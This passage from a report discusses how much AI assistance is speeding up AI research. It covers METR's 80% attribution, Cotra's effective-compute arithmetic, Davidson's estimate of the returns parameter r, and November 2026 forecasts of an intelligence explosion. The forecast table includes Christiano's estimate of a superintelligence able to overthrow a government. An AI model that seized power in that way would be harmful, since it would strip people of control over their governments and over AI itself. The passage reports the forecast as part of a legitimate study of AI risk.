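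Other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. This was more than some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. (Mowshowitz blogs as thezvi, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

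Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely gained from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. He points out that progress in the industry's best models has not sped up twice. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the doubling in 2024, those models should be improving four times as fast as before 2024. METR partly agrees with him about late 2025, when it thinks other causes probably mattered, but it attributes most of the speed-up that continues today to AI.

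Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI would have to help researchers to double the growth rate of effective compute. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software progress has to more than double in speed. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, software that had been improving 10-fold a year would have to improve 2.6 times as fast, and software that had been improving 3-fold a year would have to improve 3.3 times as fast.

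Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that software progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, so that its speed is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

Hanson had asked Moravec for this sort of production function. With experiment compute unchanged, software progress goes 2 to 3 times as fast only if labour becomes 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises the required gain to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and the same formula would give a different answer half a year earlier or later.

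If growth in effective compute keeps accelerating, uncertainty about how much compute is required matters less. Suppose that effective compute initially grows 12.3-fold a year, and that this rate, measured in orders of magnitude a year, doubles every year. A gap of 10<sup>5</sup> then closes in 2.1 years, instead of 4.6 at a constant rate, and a gap of 10<sup>12</sup> closes in 3.1 years instead of 11. Seven orders of magnitude in the requirement, Cotra's largest uncertainty, would move the date by only one year, so the main uncertainty would be whether the acceleration can continue. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

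### Can software improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips?

Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on a quantity that economists of AI call *r*. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long, and progress slows. The threshold is 1, and existing estimates fall on both sides of it.

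Forecasters estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines how scale-dependent improvements distort this estimate. He imagines a new network design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. If developers discover it while their runs are small and measure its value after scaling up, they credit research with a gain that came partly from extra compute, and they would not get that part on a fixed stock of chips.

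Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months or every year, and compute does not grow much in that time. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. Measured at the 2025 scale of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

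On a logarithmic scale, that correction lowers *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.5 and still imply an explosion, but one of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and imply a fizzle. If the true value is close to 1, a small distortion could therefore change the conclusion. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck and leans against an explosion, but he gives roughly a 15% chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

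### Forecasts in November 2026

The main forecasts from that month differ far more about software than about hardware. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he said he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study of progress in computer vision, disagreed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel had interviewed Paul Christiano a few days earlier, and Christiano's forecast appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

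| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion, as for Kokotajlo | 10–20% over the next three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

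Erdil says his main disagreement with the others is about a software-only feedback loop, in which better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of compute and data, for gains of many orders of magnitude. He thinks there isn't enough evidence for such a loop. If he is right, progress will still depend on new chips, money and data, and the slower rows and columns of the earlier table remain relevant. Kokotajlo's view implies that most of the remaining progress could happen on existing computers.

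The rapid fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity, which Cotra and Denain analysed that month, doesn't settle this, because OpenAI did not publish the training compute behind it. Davidson asks AI companies to release data on how well each year's new methods perform at the previous year's scale, as in his example. Erdil has also made forecasts that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam online store and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.
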